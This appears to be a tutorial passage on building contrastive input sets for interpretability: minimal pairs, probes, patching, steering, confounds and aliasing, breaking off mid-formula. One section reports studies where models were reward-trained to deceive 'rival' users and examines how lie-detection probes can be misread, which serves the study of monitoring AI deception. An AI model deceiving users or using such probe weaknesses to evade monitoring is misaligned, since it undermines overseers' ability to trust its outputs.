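# Designing contrastive input sets to find out what a model component represents

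## Model components, activations and the idea of a controlled contrast

A contrastive input set is a collection of neural network inputs divided into groups that differ in a chosen property, called the target property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, build these sets to find out what a component of a network represents. A component can be a single neuron, an attention head, a whole layer's output, or a direction in the space of the network's internal values. Researchers run the network on all the inputs, record the numbers the component produces, and check whether those numbers change with the target property.

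The result depends heavily on the inputs. A researcher testing whether a component represents plurality can only give the network particular texts that contain a plural, and those texts also have many other properties.

### One sentence inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, illustrate a test of subject–verb agreement with the unfinished sentence "The keys on the cabinet", which needs a plural verb such as "are" although the nearest noun is singular.

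Software first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Common words like these usually get one token each, but Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, note that the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its results to the vector at every position, and the running total at a position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Apart from some rescaling steps,

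residual stream after layer L = the token's starting vector + all attention outputs up to L + all MLP outputs up to L.

In small models this vector has hundreds of entries, and in large ones it can have tens of thousands.

The attention outputs come from attention heads, which move information between positions. In the example, the model predicts the verb at the position of "cabinet", but the evidence for a plural subject is three tokens earlier, at "keys", so some head has to move that information to "cabinet". For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, uses the weights to combine information from them, and adds the result to the residual stream. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and compresses it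 back to the original length. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at "cabinet" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

An activation is the number or vector that a component produces on a given input. At one position, a neuron's activation is a single number and an attention head's is a vector. To measure how far an activation extends in a particular direction, the researcher takes the dot product of the activation and that direction.

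Single neurons often respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence for this. Much recent work therefore studies directions instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Each learned direction is called a sparse autoencoder feature, and researchers usually label it by looking for what the inputs that activate it have in common.

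Other studies examine how components work together. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on a task. According to Hanna and colleagues, it is generally no more than 5% of the model. To check a proposed circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and see whether the behaviour persists.

### Why one input says little

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.2 at the word "cabinet". The text is English, it mentions furniture, a prepositional phrase has just ended, a verb should come next, the subject is plural, and the word is fifth in the text. Any of these properties could explain the activation, as could a combination of them or something nobody has thought of.

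Lincroft and colleagues saw newcomers run into this problem when they gave thirteen philosophy graduate students a tool that shows which tokens a layer's intermediate state is closest to. Of the ten who finished the tutorial, nine found something that looked interesting on their own prompts. One student, curious about gender stereotypes, wrote a prompt that listed male and female word pairs and ended in "pilot:". Several earlier layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer favored another token. The student was still "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions".

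A comparison helps because it cancels whatever the two inputs share. The arithmetic is simplest under the linear representation hypothesis, which in its strong form holds that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept:

h(x) ≈ a₁(x)·d₁ + a₂(x)·d₂ + a₃(x)·d₃ + …

Here h(x) is the activation on input x, each d is a direction and each a(x) is the strength of that concept on x. Subtracting the activation on a second input x′ leaves

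h(x) − h(x′) ≈ (a₁(x) − a₁(x′))·d₁ + (a₂(x) − a₂(x′))·d₂ + …

and every concept with equal strength on both inputs drops out. With invented strengths:

| Concept | "The keys on the cabinet" | "The key on the cabinet" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A verb is due | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Furniture | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Plural subject | 2 | 0 | 2 |

On the first input alone, the plural subject is the weakest of the four signals. After the subtraction it is the only one left.

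Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation and list representations that do not fit it. The subtraction also keeps everything that differs between the inputs, including confounds, which are properties that vary together with the target property. "Keys" and "key", for example, differ in spelling and probably in how often they occur. The subtraction removes whatever is the same on both inputs. This pair can therefore help to find where the model represents the number of the subject, but not how it predicts that a verb comes next, because that happens on both inputs.

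### Three designs and five ways to read them

The simplest design is the minimal pair, two inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in the target property. An example is "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet".

A counterfactual input is an altered version of an original input. In an intervention, its activations replace the original ones. Lincroft and colleagues, for example, replace activations from "The Colosseum is in" with activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in". The same two texts can serve as a minimal pair if the researcher only reads the activations, or as original and counterfactual if the researcher also transplants them.

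Grouped stimuli are sets of unpaired inputs, sorted by whether, or how much, they have the target property. An example is a hundred favourable film reviews and a hundred unfavourable ones, where no review is a rewrite of another. The inputs without the property form the comparison group. Grouped stimuli suit properties that a small edit can't add or remove, but they introduce many more incidental differences than paired inputs do.

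The simplest way to use the inputs is to compare activations directly, for instance by counting the pairs in which a neuron is more active on the plural member. For vectors, researchers often compute the difference of means, which is the average activation on one group minus the average on the other. If the first group averages (5, 1, 3) and the second (5, 1, 1), the difference is (0, 0, 2), and the researcher takes that vector as the direction for the property. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict the property from the activations. They then test it on inputs left out of training.

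Comparing activations, taking a difference of means and training a probe all leave the model's computation unchanged, whereas activation patching and steering alter it as the model runs. Lincroft and colleagues describe a version of activation patching that uses three runs. In the first, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". In the second, it processes "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum run but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the prediction moves towards "Paris", the activation from the Eiffel Tower run carried information that distinguishes the two sentences.

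Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model generates text, to test whether the output changes as expected. The direction often comes from contrasting examples, such as a sentence by someone who is happy and one by someone who is not. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Reliability varied considerably between behaviours and was higher where the activation differences within the example pairs pointed in similar directions. Checking how similar these differences are can therefore help a researcher assess a direction.

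### The minimal pair before neural networks

The term "minimal pair" comes from linguistics. "Pat" and "bat" differ in one sound and mean different things, which shows that the difference between p and b can change meaning in English. The test is much older than the term. Kibort, in *Tracking the origins of the concept 'feature'*, finds it in the First Grammatical Treatise, which an anonymous Icelander wrote in the mid-twelfth century to reform Icelandic spelling. The writer used pairs of words to show which differences in sound marked differences in meaning and so should be spelled with separate letters.

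Linguists also met the method's main difficulty early, which is that two items can differ in several ways at once. Dresher's *Contrast in Phonology 1867–1967* gives the example of the English words "bait" and "bet". The vowel in "bait" is longer and tenser, and it ends in a glide towards another vowel. The pair proves that the two vowels contrast, but it cannot show which difference matters, because the three always occur together. In 1877 the phonetician Henry Sweet addressed this by looking at cases where the differences occur separately. He observed that a speaker can lengthen a short vowel without turning it into its long counterpart, and that tenseness varies among English speakers, so he settled on the glide as the distinguishing feature. A researcher who finds a neuron that separates two sets of sentences often faces the same problem, because the sets differ in several ways and the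 neuron could be responding to any of them.

Brain imaging applies the same logic to groups of stimuli. Researchers scan people under two conditions, only one of which involves the ability they are studying, and attribute differences in a region's response to that ability. For example, they locate language areas by comparing responses to sentences with responses to lists of non-words.

In natural language processing, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, tested models' behaviour without looking inside them. They made small edits to test items from ten datasets, usually changing the right answer, for example by changing two dogs in a picture caption to three. Performance fell by up to 25%. They point out that such sets can show that a model lacks an ability but cannot confirm that it has one, because nobody can write out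 every close variant of an item. Input sets used to study activations have the same limitation.

### Responding, decodable, used

Researchers who say that a component "represents" a property may mean any of three things. The weakest is that the component responds to the property, meaning its activation differs, on average, between inputs with and without it. Another is that the property is decodable, meaning a classifier can recover it from the activations. The strongest is that the model uses the information, so changing that information changes what the model does.

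A property can be decodable even if no single neuron responds to it. Suppose two neurons have activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1), equally often, on plural inputs, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1), equally often, on singular ones. Each neuron averages zero on both groups, so the difference of means is zero and a linear probe does no better than chance. A classifier that multiplies the two activations gets every case right. Whether a property counts as decodable therefore depends partly on the classifier. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a similar result from the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still decode task variables after leaving out the individually selective neurons.

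A property can be decodable from an activation without making up much of it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example from a speech model tuned to identify speakers. A probe could recover phonetic information from the model's top layers with non-trivial accuracy, yet phonetic features contributed almost nothing to reconstructing the same activations.

The gap that matters most for safety and control is between the information that can be decoded from a model's activations and the information the model uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, measured this gap in a setting where they knew the right answer. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a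 correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions the probe relied on did not reduce the models' accuracy. But blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random connection cut it by 0.014.

The depth and distance information seems to be present but unused only at the particular place where that intervention was made. In the same study, intervening on the vectors from which the head computes its attention weights showed that the depth and distance directions did play a part. The models also had only two layers with one head each.

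Larger models show a similar gap, though not consistently. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) decoded the relation between a concept and its parent category from all four models it tested. The matching directions had a fairly strong effect on the predicted words in two Llama models, but often only a weak one in Qwen3 14B.

A component can also affect the output even when probes find little information in it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. Patching the middle-layer activations at the objects' positions flipped the predicted count, although probes found little count information there. In the final layer, probes decoded the count well but patching had no effect on the prediction, so a researcher who used only probes would have picked the wrong layer.

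Even a successful intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does, a distinction Hu and colleagues describe as causal relevance versus causal role. If ablating a head ruins subject–verb agreement, the head matters for agreement, but it might carry the subject's number, find the subject, or keep some later component working. Distinguishing these roles requires further contrasts, using inputs on which they would produce different results.

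Before writing any inputs, the researcher states the claim, including which sense of "represents" it uses, and lists the rival properties that would produce the same result. The researcher then writes the inputs as minimal pairs, as counterfactual inputs for patching, or as groups with a suitable comparison group. The next step is to balance format, length and topic across the set and consider where the texts came from, since the source can change which features appear. Finally, the researcher runs tests that could count against the hypothesis, both on new inputs and by intervention.

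## What a contrast can and cannot identify

A researcher starts by stating the claim precisely enough that it could be shown to be false. "This neuron represents sentiment" is too vague. A better version specifies the component, the position, the kind of text and the expected result: "On film reviews, this neuron is more active at the last token when the review is favourable than when it is unfavourable." This claim is only about how the neuron responds, so comparing activations is enough to test it.

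The researcher then lists every other property that could produce the same result. Favourable reviews may contain more exclamation marks, use the word "great" more often, be shorter or discuss different films. Each of these is a rival explanation if it is more common in one group than in the other and the component responds to it. The researcher can check how common a property is by counting, but usually does not yet know whether the component responds to it, so any property that differs between the groups stays on the list.

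Overlooking a rival explanation can lead researchers to misidentify what a component represents. One lie detector in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) flagged 88% of lies, but also 95% of the honest answers in which the model denied knowing something, because it was detecting denials. Its overall accuracy still looked good, since only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were denials.

### How much of a difference comes from a confound

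Suppose that a neuron's activation on a review is a sum of separate effects:

activation = a + b_target × T + b_confound × C + noise

T is 1 for a favourable review and 0 for an unfavourable one. C is 1 if the review contains an exclamation mark and 0 otherwise. The baseline a is the same for every review, and the noise averages to zero in both groups. Each of the two b values is the amount that its property adds to the activation.

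Let p1 be the share of favourable reviews with an exclamation mark, and p0 the share of unfavourable ones. The favourable group then averages a + b_target + b_confound × p1, and the unfavourable group averages a + b_confound × p0. Subtracting the second from the first gives

D = b_target + b_confound × (p1 − p0).

Take a neuron that responds weakly to sentiment, with b_target = 0.4, and strongly to exclamation marks, with b_confound = 2. If 90% of the favourable reviews and 10% of the unfavourable ones have exclamation marks, then

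D = 0.4 + 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.0.

The researcher sees a difference of 2.0, of which 1.6 comes from punctuation. A neuron with no response to sentiment would still give 1.6. If the researcher balances the set so that exclamation marks are equally common in both groups, the second term is zero and D is 0.4. Under this formula, D is the same whether the shared rate of exclamation marks is 0%, 50% or 90%.

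With 100,000 reviews in each group instead of 100, the researcher would only measure the misleading 2.0 more precisely. A confound can also hide a real effect. If 30% of the favourable reviews and 50% of the unfavourable ones had exclamation marks, D would be 0.4 + 2 × (−0.2) = 0, and the neuron would seem not to respond to sentiment.

Each additional confound adds another term. For a property that comes in degrees, such as length, the group averages replace the shares. If each extra word adds 0.02 to the activation and the favourable reviews are 30 words longer on average, length contributes 0.6 to the difference in average activation between the groups.

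Medical statisticians use the same product when they compare treatments given to different groups of patients. In *Quantitative bias analysis for unmeasured confounding in unanchored population-adjusted indirect comparisons*, Ren, Ren and colleagues (2025) give the bias from leaving out one yes-or-no characteristic as the characteristic's effect on the outcome multiplied by the difference in how common it is between the treatment groups, among patients who match on the recorded characteristics. One use they describe is a tipping-point analysis to find the values at which an unmeasured characteristic would change a study's conclusion.

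An interpretability researcher can do the same with a rival that is hard to measure. A property that is 50 percentage points more common in one group would need an effect of 4 to explain all of a difference of 2.0. If nothing the researcher has tried changes the neuron's activation by more than 2, that rival is unlikely to explain the whole difference alone, although several smaller ones together could.

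### The same formula for directions

For vectors, each effect has a direction as well as a size, and the difference of means becomes

difference of means = v_target + (p1 − p0) × v_confound.

The confound now changes the direction of the difference of means as well as its size. Suppose that favourable sentiment adds (0.4, 0) to the activation and an exclamation mark adds (0, 2). If the share of reviews with an exclamation mark is 0.9 among favourable reviews and 0.1 among unfavourable ones, the difference of means is (0.4, 1.6), which points mostly along the exclamation-mark axis. If the researcher scores new reviews by their dot product with this direction and leaves out the baseline, a favourable review without exclamation marks scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and an unfavourable review with one scores 2 × 1.6 = 3.2.

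This direction would nevertheless pass an ordinary test. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means the ranking tends to be reversed. On new reviews with the same mix of punctuation, and ignoring noise, the AUROC is 0.99, because exclamation marks nearly always go with favourable reviews. The direction misranks a pair only when the favourable review lacks exclamation marks and the unfavourable one has them, and it misranks every such pair. Held-out examples from the same source contain the same confound, so testing on them does not expose it.

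Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found a similar problem with directions meant to represent whether a model's answer is correct. Such a direction could instead represent the model's own judgement of the answer, since a model usually endorses its correct answers and rejects its wrong ones. Lu had four models answer questions about mathematics and films, asked each model whether it believed its answer, and kept the confident judgements. Lu then computed the difference of means between correct and wrong answers in one subject and tested it in the other, using only answers where correctness and the model's judgement disagreed.

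A direction for correctness should rank correct answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed. In all eight tests, the endorsed wrong answers tended to rank higher instead, with an AUROC for that ordering of 0.567 to 0.874. A researcher can therefore label examples purely by correctness and still get a direction that follows something else. Lu selected questions to which the model gave both correct and wrong answers, so the results don't show how often correctness and endorsement conflict in ordinary use.

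Lu's algebra gives the same formula. If a researcher compares only endorsed correct answers with rejected wrong ones, p1 is 1 and p0 is 0, so the difference of means is the full correctness effect plus the full self-judgement effect. On the conflicting answers the two effects oppose each other, so the ranking shows which is larger.

### When effects do not add up

The formula assumes that a favourable review raises the activation by 0.4 whether or not it contains an exclamation mark. This assumption is called additivity, and it can fail. A neuron might respond to enthusiasm, for example, and so react much more to praise with an exclamation mark than to either alone. To allow for this, the researcher adds an interaction term, which counts only when both properties are present:

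activation = a + b_target × T + b_confound × C + b_interaction × T × C + noise

The difference between the groups is now

D = b_target + b_confound × (p1 − p0) + b_interaction × p1.

Balancing removes the middle term but not the last one. With b_target = 0.4 and b_interaction = 3, a balanced set gives a different answer for each share of exclamation marks:

| Share of both groups with exclamation marks | Measured difference |
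|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 3.1 |

Each of these figures is a correct average over a particular mix of texts. Two researchers with perfectly balanced sets could therefore report effects of 0.7 and 3.1 for the same neuron. If b_interaction were −0.8 and half the reviews had exclamation marks, the measured effect would be zero, even though sentiment would raise the activation by 0.4 in reviews without exclamation marks and lower it by 0.4 in reviews with them.

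Interactions should be common in transformers, because neurons are nonlinear. Imagine a neuron that computes 0.4 × T + 2 × C − 2, where T is 1 for a favourable review and C is 1 if there is an exclamation mark, and outputs zero whenever the total is negative. A favourable review alone gives −1.6 and an exclamation mark alone gives 0, so the output is zero in both cases. With both, the output is 0.4. The two features add together in the neuron's input, but they change its output only when both are present. A researcher who tested the neuron only on reviews without exclamation marks would conclude that it does not respond to sentiment.

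Brain-imaging researchers debated this issue in the 1990s. In most early studies, they attributed the difference in brain activity between two tasks to the process that only one of them involved. In *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), Friston and Price call this "our first misconception". This inference relied on pure insertion, the assumption that a process can be added to a task without changing the existing processes or triggering others.

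Friston and colleagues had made the classic criticism in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996). Their example was naming an object, which involves recognising it and retrieving the sound of its name. Retrieving a name did not by itself activate the inferotemporal region, on the underside of the brain, but it strongly changed how that region responded to objects. In the terms used above, this is a large interaction between retrieval and recognition. Researchers who measured retrieval without object recognition would have concluded that the region played no part in retrieval.

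Their remedy was a factorial design, which tests the properties in every combination. The researcher can then compare the effect of one property with and without the other. By 2011, Friston and Price wrote, their unit had used at least two factors in every design for nearly a decade. The primer *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, on a method that measures brain activity with light, still calls subtraction a useful starting point and recommends several different control conditions to make the result more specific.

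Truth and negation interact in a similar way in language models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compares two directions. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other separates them for affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France", but gives reversed results for negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France". At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 0.1. By the middle layers, the general direction accounted for more than the reversing one. A researcher who used only affirmative statements and looked only at an early layer would probably find a "truth direction" that fails on negated statements.

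*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) separates the two parts by computing the true-minus-false difference once for affirmative statements and once for negated ones, then adding and subtracting the results. With invented results of (2, 1) and (2, −1), adding them gives (4, 0), the general direction, and subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 2), the part that reverses. Affirmative statements alone would give (2, 1), a mixture of both.

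### Perfect aliasing and the ally and rival game

In the review example, exclamation marks usually but not always went with favourable reviews, so a researcher could use the few exceptions to estimate the two effects separately. If every favourable review had an exclamation mark and no unfavourable one did, the formula would reduce to D = b_target + b_confound. A difference of 2.4 could then come from 0.4 and 2, from 2.4 and 0, or from any other pair with the same sum, and no analysis of that set could show which pair was correct.

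Statisticians call this aliasing. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example in which the experimenter sets a third factor according to the product of the first two. The experiment then cannot separate the effect of the third factor from the interaction of the first two.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how aliasing can mislead researchers who use probes to detect deception. They train a probe to read the truth from a model's activations, and if the probe scores below chance when the model deceives, they may conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Jayabahu built a game in which the right answer is known. The system prompt contains a secret bit, for instance that an access flag is 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should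 tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings are given in the prompt. The letters change from trial to trial.

Each trial has four labels. In this example the bit is 1, and the code is L for 0 and K for 1:

| Label | What it records | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The value the model should report | 1 | 0 |
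| Letter | Whether the letter for that value comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Given answer | The value the model actually reports | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on ally trials and calls it a truth probe. On every ally trial, the truth and the prescribed answer are the same number, so training a prescribed-answer probe would use the same activations and labels and produce the same probe. High accuracy on new ally trials can't show whether the probe tracks the truth or the prescribed answer, because the two labels agree there too.

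The two labels differ on rival trials, where the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. The probe's AUROC for truth is the chance that a random trial with bit 1 scores higher than a random trial with bit 0. Scoring the probe against the prescribed answer swaps the positive and negative trials, so that AUROC is the chance that the trial with bit 0 scores higher. Ties count as half toward each, so the two AUROCs sum to exactly one.

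Suppose two rival trials with bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with bit 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. The bit-1 trial scores higher in only one of the four possible pairs, 0.4 against 0.3. The probe's AUROC is therefore 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. A very low AUROC for truth is the same result as a very high AUROC for the prescribed answer.

For his main result, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had a truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A second probe, trained on both ally and rival trials with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still decodable, and the first probe's low score was not evidence against this.

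Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained on the same game, learned to give rivals one constant answer whatever the bit was. Their ally-trained probes scored higher for truth on rival trials (0.815 and 0.969), even though the training labels were aliased in exactly the same way. Aliased training data doesn't determine which label a probe will follow on other inputs, so a researcher has to test the probe on inputs where the labels differ.

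Separating the labels may not explain all of the mixed Gemma probe's improvement over the other probe. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, roughly 700 against 350, and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. It also needed rival trials labelled with the truth, which someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught deceiving may not have.

The prompt also states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a stored copy of it. Jayabahu tested this with prompts that instead give two quantities and a rule for working out the bit, such as the lengths of two queues and the rule that the bit is 1 if the first is shorter. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, although the model deceived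 rivals only about half the time and answered 73% of ally trials correctly.

This version of the game also risked aliasing. If the rule were always "more than", the bit would be identical to whether the first quantity was larger, so Jayabahu used both "more than" and "fewer than". When he trained a probe with only one form of the rule and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell to 0.000 at layers 16 and 20.

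### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare a model under several conditions, such as different prompts or stages of training. They can either refit the probe, training a new one for each condition, or freeze it, training it once and using it for all of them. If the labels are aliased, this choice can determine the result.

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen versions of an instruction about how to answer rivals, without changing the model's weights. A single probe trained on one reference version had truth AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials from the other fourteen, with no reversals. Probes refitted on each version's ally trials scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on the same rival trials. On their own, the refitted scores would suggest that some wordings invert the model's representation of truth.

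For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had perfect accuracy on held-out ally trials. Many boundaries can separate the ally trials perfectly, and small changes in the activations can probably change which one training finds. A difference between refitted probes may therefore come from the probes as well as from the model. Two other wordings gave refitted scores of 0.998 and 0.080, even though the model deceived rivals about 80% of the time under both.

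A frozen probe, however, may not carry over to a new task. Jayabahu took a mixed probe from the game that states the bit and used it on the version where the model had to work the bit out. For the reward-trained Gemma model, the frozen probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. The frozen score shows whether an old direction still works, and the refitted score shows whether any linear direction does. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores before treating a difference as a change in the model.

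### Finding the input that separates two explanations

For every rival on the list, the researcher looks for an input on which the rival and the target property predict different results. If the set contains no such input, the two properties are aliased, and the set can't support the claim that the component represents the target rather than the rival. If it contains only a few, the researcher should report the results on those inputs separately, because a good overall score can hide a complete failure on them.

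The table below applies this to earlier examples and has empty rows for a reader's own claim. It can only cover rival explanations that somebody has thought of, so it helps to ask a colleague who doubts the claim to add some.

| Target property | Rival property | What the rival predicts | Input that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject is plural | The nearest noun is plural | High activation whenever the last noun is plural | "The key on the cabinets" |
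| The subject is plural | The subject ends in "s" | Low activation for plurals without an "s" | "The children in the room" |
| The review is favourable | It contains exclamation marks | High activation on angry reviews with exclamation marks | An unfavourable review with exclamation marks |
| The answer is correct | The model judges its answer correct | High scores for errors that the model endorses | A wrong answer that the model endorses |
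| The model is lying | The model denies knowing something | High scores for truthful denials | An honest denial |
| The secret bit is 1 | The prescribed answer is 1 | Reversed ranking when the user is a rival | A rival trial |
| | | | |
| | | | |

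## Writing minimal pairs

A researcher can often separate a target property from other candidates by changing as little of a sentence as possible. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a collection of pairs for comparing interpretability methods, pairs "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", with "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". A researcher could use this pair to test the claim that a neuron is more active after a plural subject than after a singular one.

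### From the edit to the reading

The researcher starts with the smallest edit that changes the target property. Adding an "s" to "author" makes the subject plural and changes nothing else in the sentence, including the second noun, which serves as a distractor. If the second noun also changed, a difference in the neuron's response could be due to either noun.

Both versions should also have the same number of tokens, so that every later word has the same position in each. A rare plural can take two tokens where its singular takes one. If that happened in most pairs, a neuron that responds to position would look like a neuron for plurals. Running the tokenizer over every pair reveals these mismatches. When equal lengths are impossible, the researcher can compare activations at matching words, as Arora and colleagues do by using the last token of each part of the sentence. The versions still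 differ in length, so length remains a rival explanation.

The next step is to counterbalance which version comes first, especially when one prompt contains both versions, for example to ask which is more natural. If the plural version always came first, a component that marks the first option would seem to represent plurality. When Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) tested native speakers on *BLiMP-RO*, a set of Romanian pairs, they put the target sentence first in half of the trials. When a model reads the versions in separate runs, their order has no effect, because the model keeps nothing between runs. The researcher should then balance which version was written first, since an edited sentence often reads less naturally than its original. Half of the pairs should begin as plural sentences and half as singular ones. For activation patching, the plural version should also supply the transplanted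 activation in half of the pairs, and the singular version in the other half.

Minimal pairs should come from more than one template, even if one template can be filled with many different words. In "The authors near the senators", the subject is always the second word, so pairs from this template can't distinguish "the subject is plural" from "the second word is plural", however many there are. Adding "Near the senators, the authors" separates the two explanations because the subject is no longer the second word.

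Before looking inside the model, the researcher checks that it handles both versions. Among the models that Arora and colleagues tested, accuracy at preferring the right continuation ranged from 62% at 14 million parameters to 89% at 6.9 billion, compared with 50% for guessing. If a neuron in the smallest model shows no difference, that may be because the model hardly tracks the subject's number. The two versions need separate scores, because a model that always prefers "are" gets every plural sentence right and every singular one wrong. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) includes this check, on 160 randomly chosen pairs for each construction.

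Finally, the researcher reads the activations at a position after the edit. Before the edit, the two inputs are identical, and so are the activations, because in this kind of language model each activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens. At the edited word, a difference may show only that "author" and "authors" are different tokens. At "senators", the current token is the same in both versions, so any difference must come from earlier in the sentence.

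In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) used token position as a control. They computed difference-of-means directions between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences at three positions: the word where the error becomes clear, the final punctuation mark, and the token just before the error. At that earlier token, the wording may already differ, but neither version is ungrammatical yet, so a direction for grammaticality should fail there. The directions did fail, scoring between 2.62 points below and 1.65 points above the level expected from shuffled labels. Based on this range, Li and Kim required a margin of at least 5 points to count a direction as successful elsewhere.

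### The paired statistic

For each pair, the researcher subtracts the activation on the singular version from the activation on the plural one. With n pairs and differences d₁ to dₙ,

mean difference = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

standard error = s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. The standard error estimates how far the mean difference would typically move if the researcher repeated the measurement with new pairs of the same kind. Here are five invented pairs:

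| Pair | Plural | Singular | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.158, so the standard error is 0.158 / √5 = 0.07. The mean difference is more than five times the standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 0.60.

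Now suppose the researcher loses track of which sentences belong together and treats the columns as two unrelated groups. The difference between the means is still 0.4, but its standard error now depends on the variance within each column, 5.95 and 5.52:

standard error = √(5.95/5 + 5.52/5) = 1.51.

An effect of 0.4 is invisible against an error of 1.51. To bring the error down to 0.07 without pairing, the researcher would need about 2,300 sentences in each group. The activations run from 2 to 8 because the sentences differ in topic, wording and much else, and subtracting within pairs removes that variation. In general,

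variance of the differences = variance of plural + variance of singular − 2 × covariance.

Pairing therefore helps only as far as the two members of a pair rise and fall together.

The same thing happens with real sentences. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) scored a set of Dutch minimal pairs by the average log probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to each token. The grammatical sentence scored higher than its partner in 84% of pairs, but a random grammatical sentence from the set scored higher than a random ungrammatical one only 62% of the time.

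The standard error assumes that the pairs are independent, and pairs from one template usually aren't. It is safer to average the differences within each template and then treat each template as one observation. Five templates with 200 pairs each then count as five observations, which is a more realistic sample size if the claim is about English sentences in general.

### Which units respond to agreement errors

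In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (December 2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues used minimal pairs to test whether language models use the same parts to handle different grammatical rules. Their main source was *BLiMP* (2019), the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 English grammatical phenomena. Each pair contrasts a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one.

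They ran seven open-weight models on the sentences and recorded every unit at the last token, where a unit is one entry in the output vector of a layer. They took the absolute value of each activation and compared the two groups with a Welch t-test, which divides the difference in means by its standard error without assuming that the groups vary equally:

t = (mean magnitude on grammatical − mean magnitude on ungrammatical) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n),

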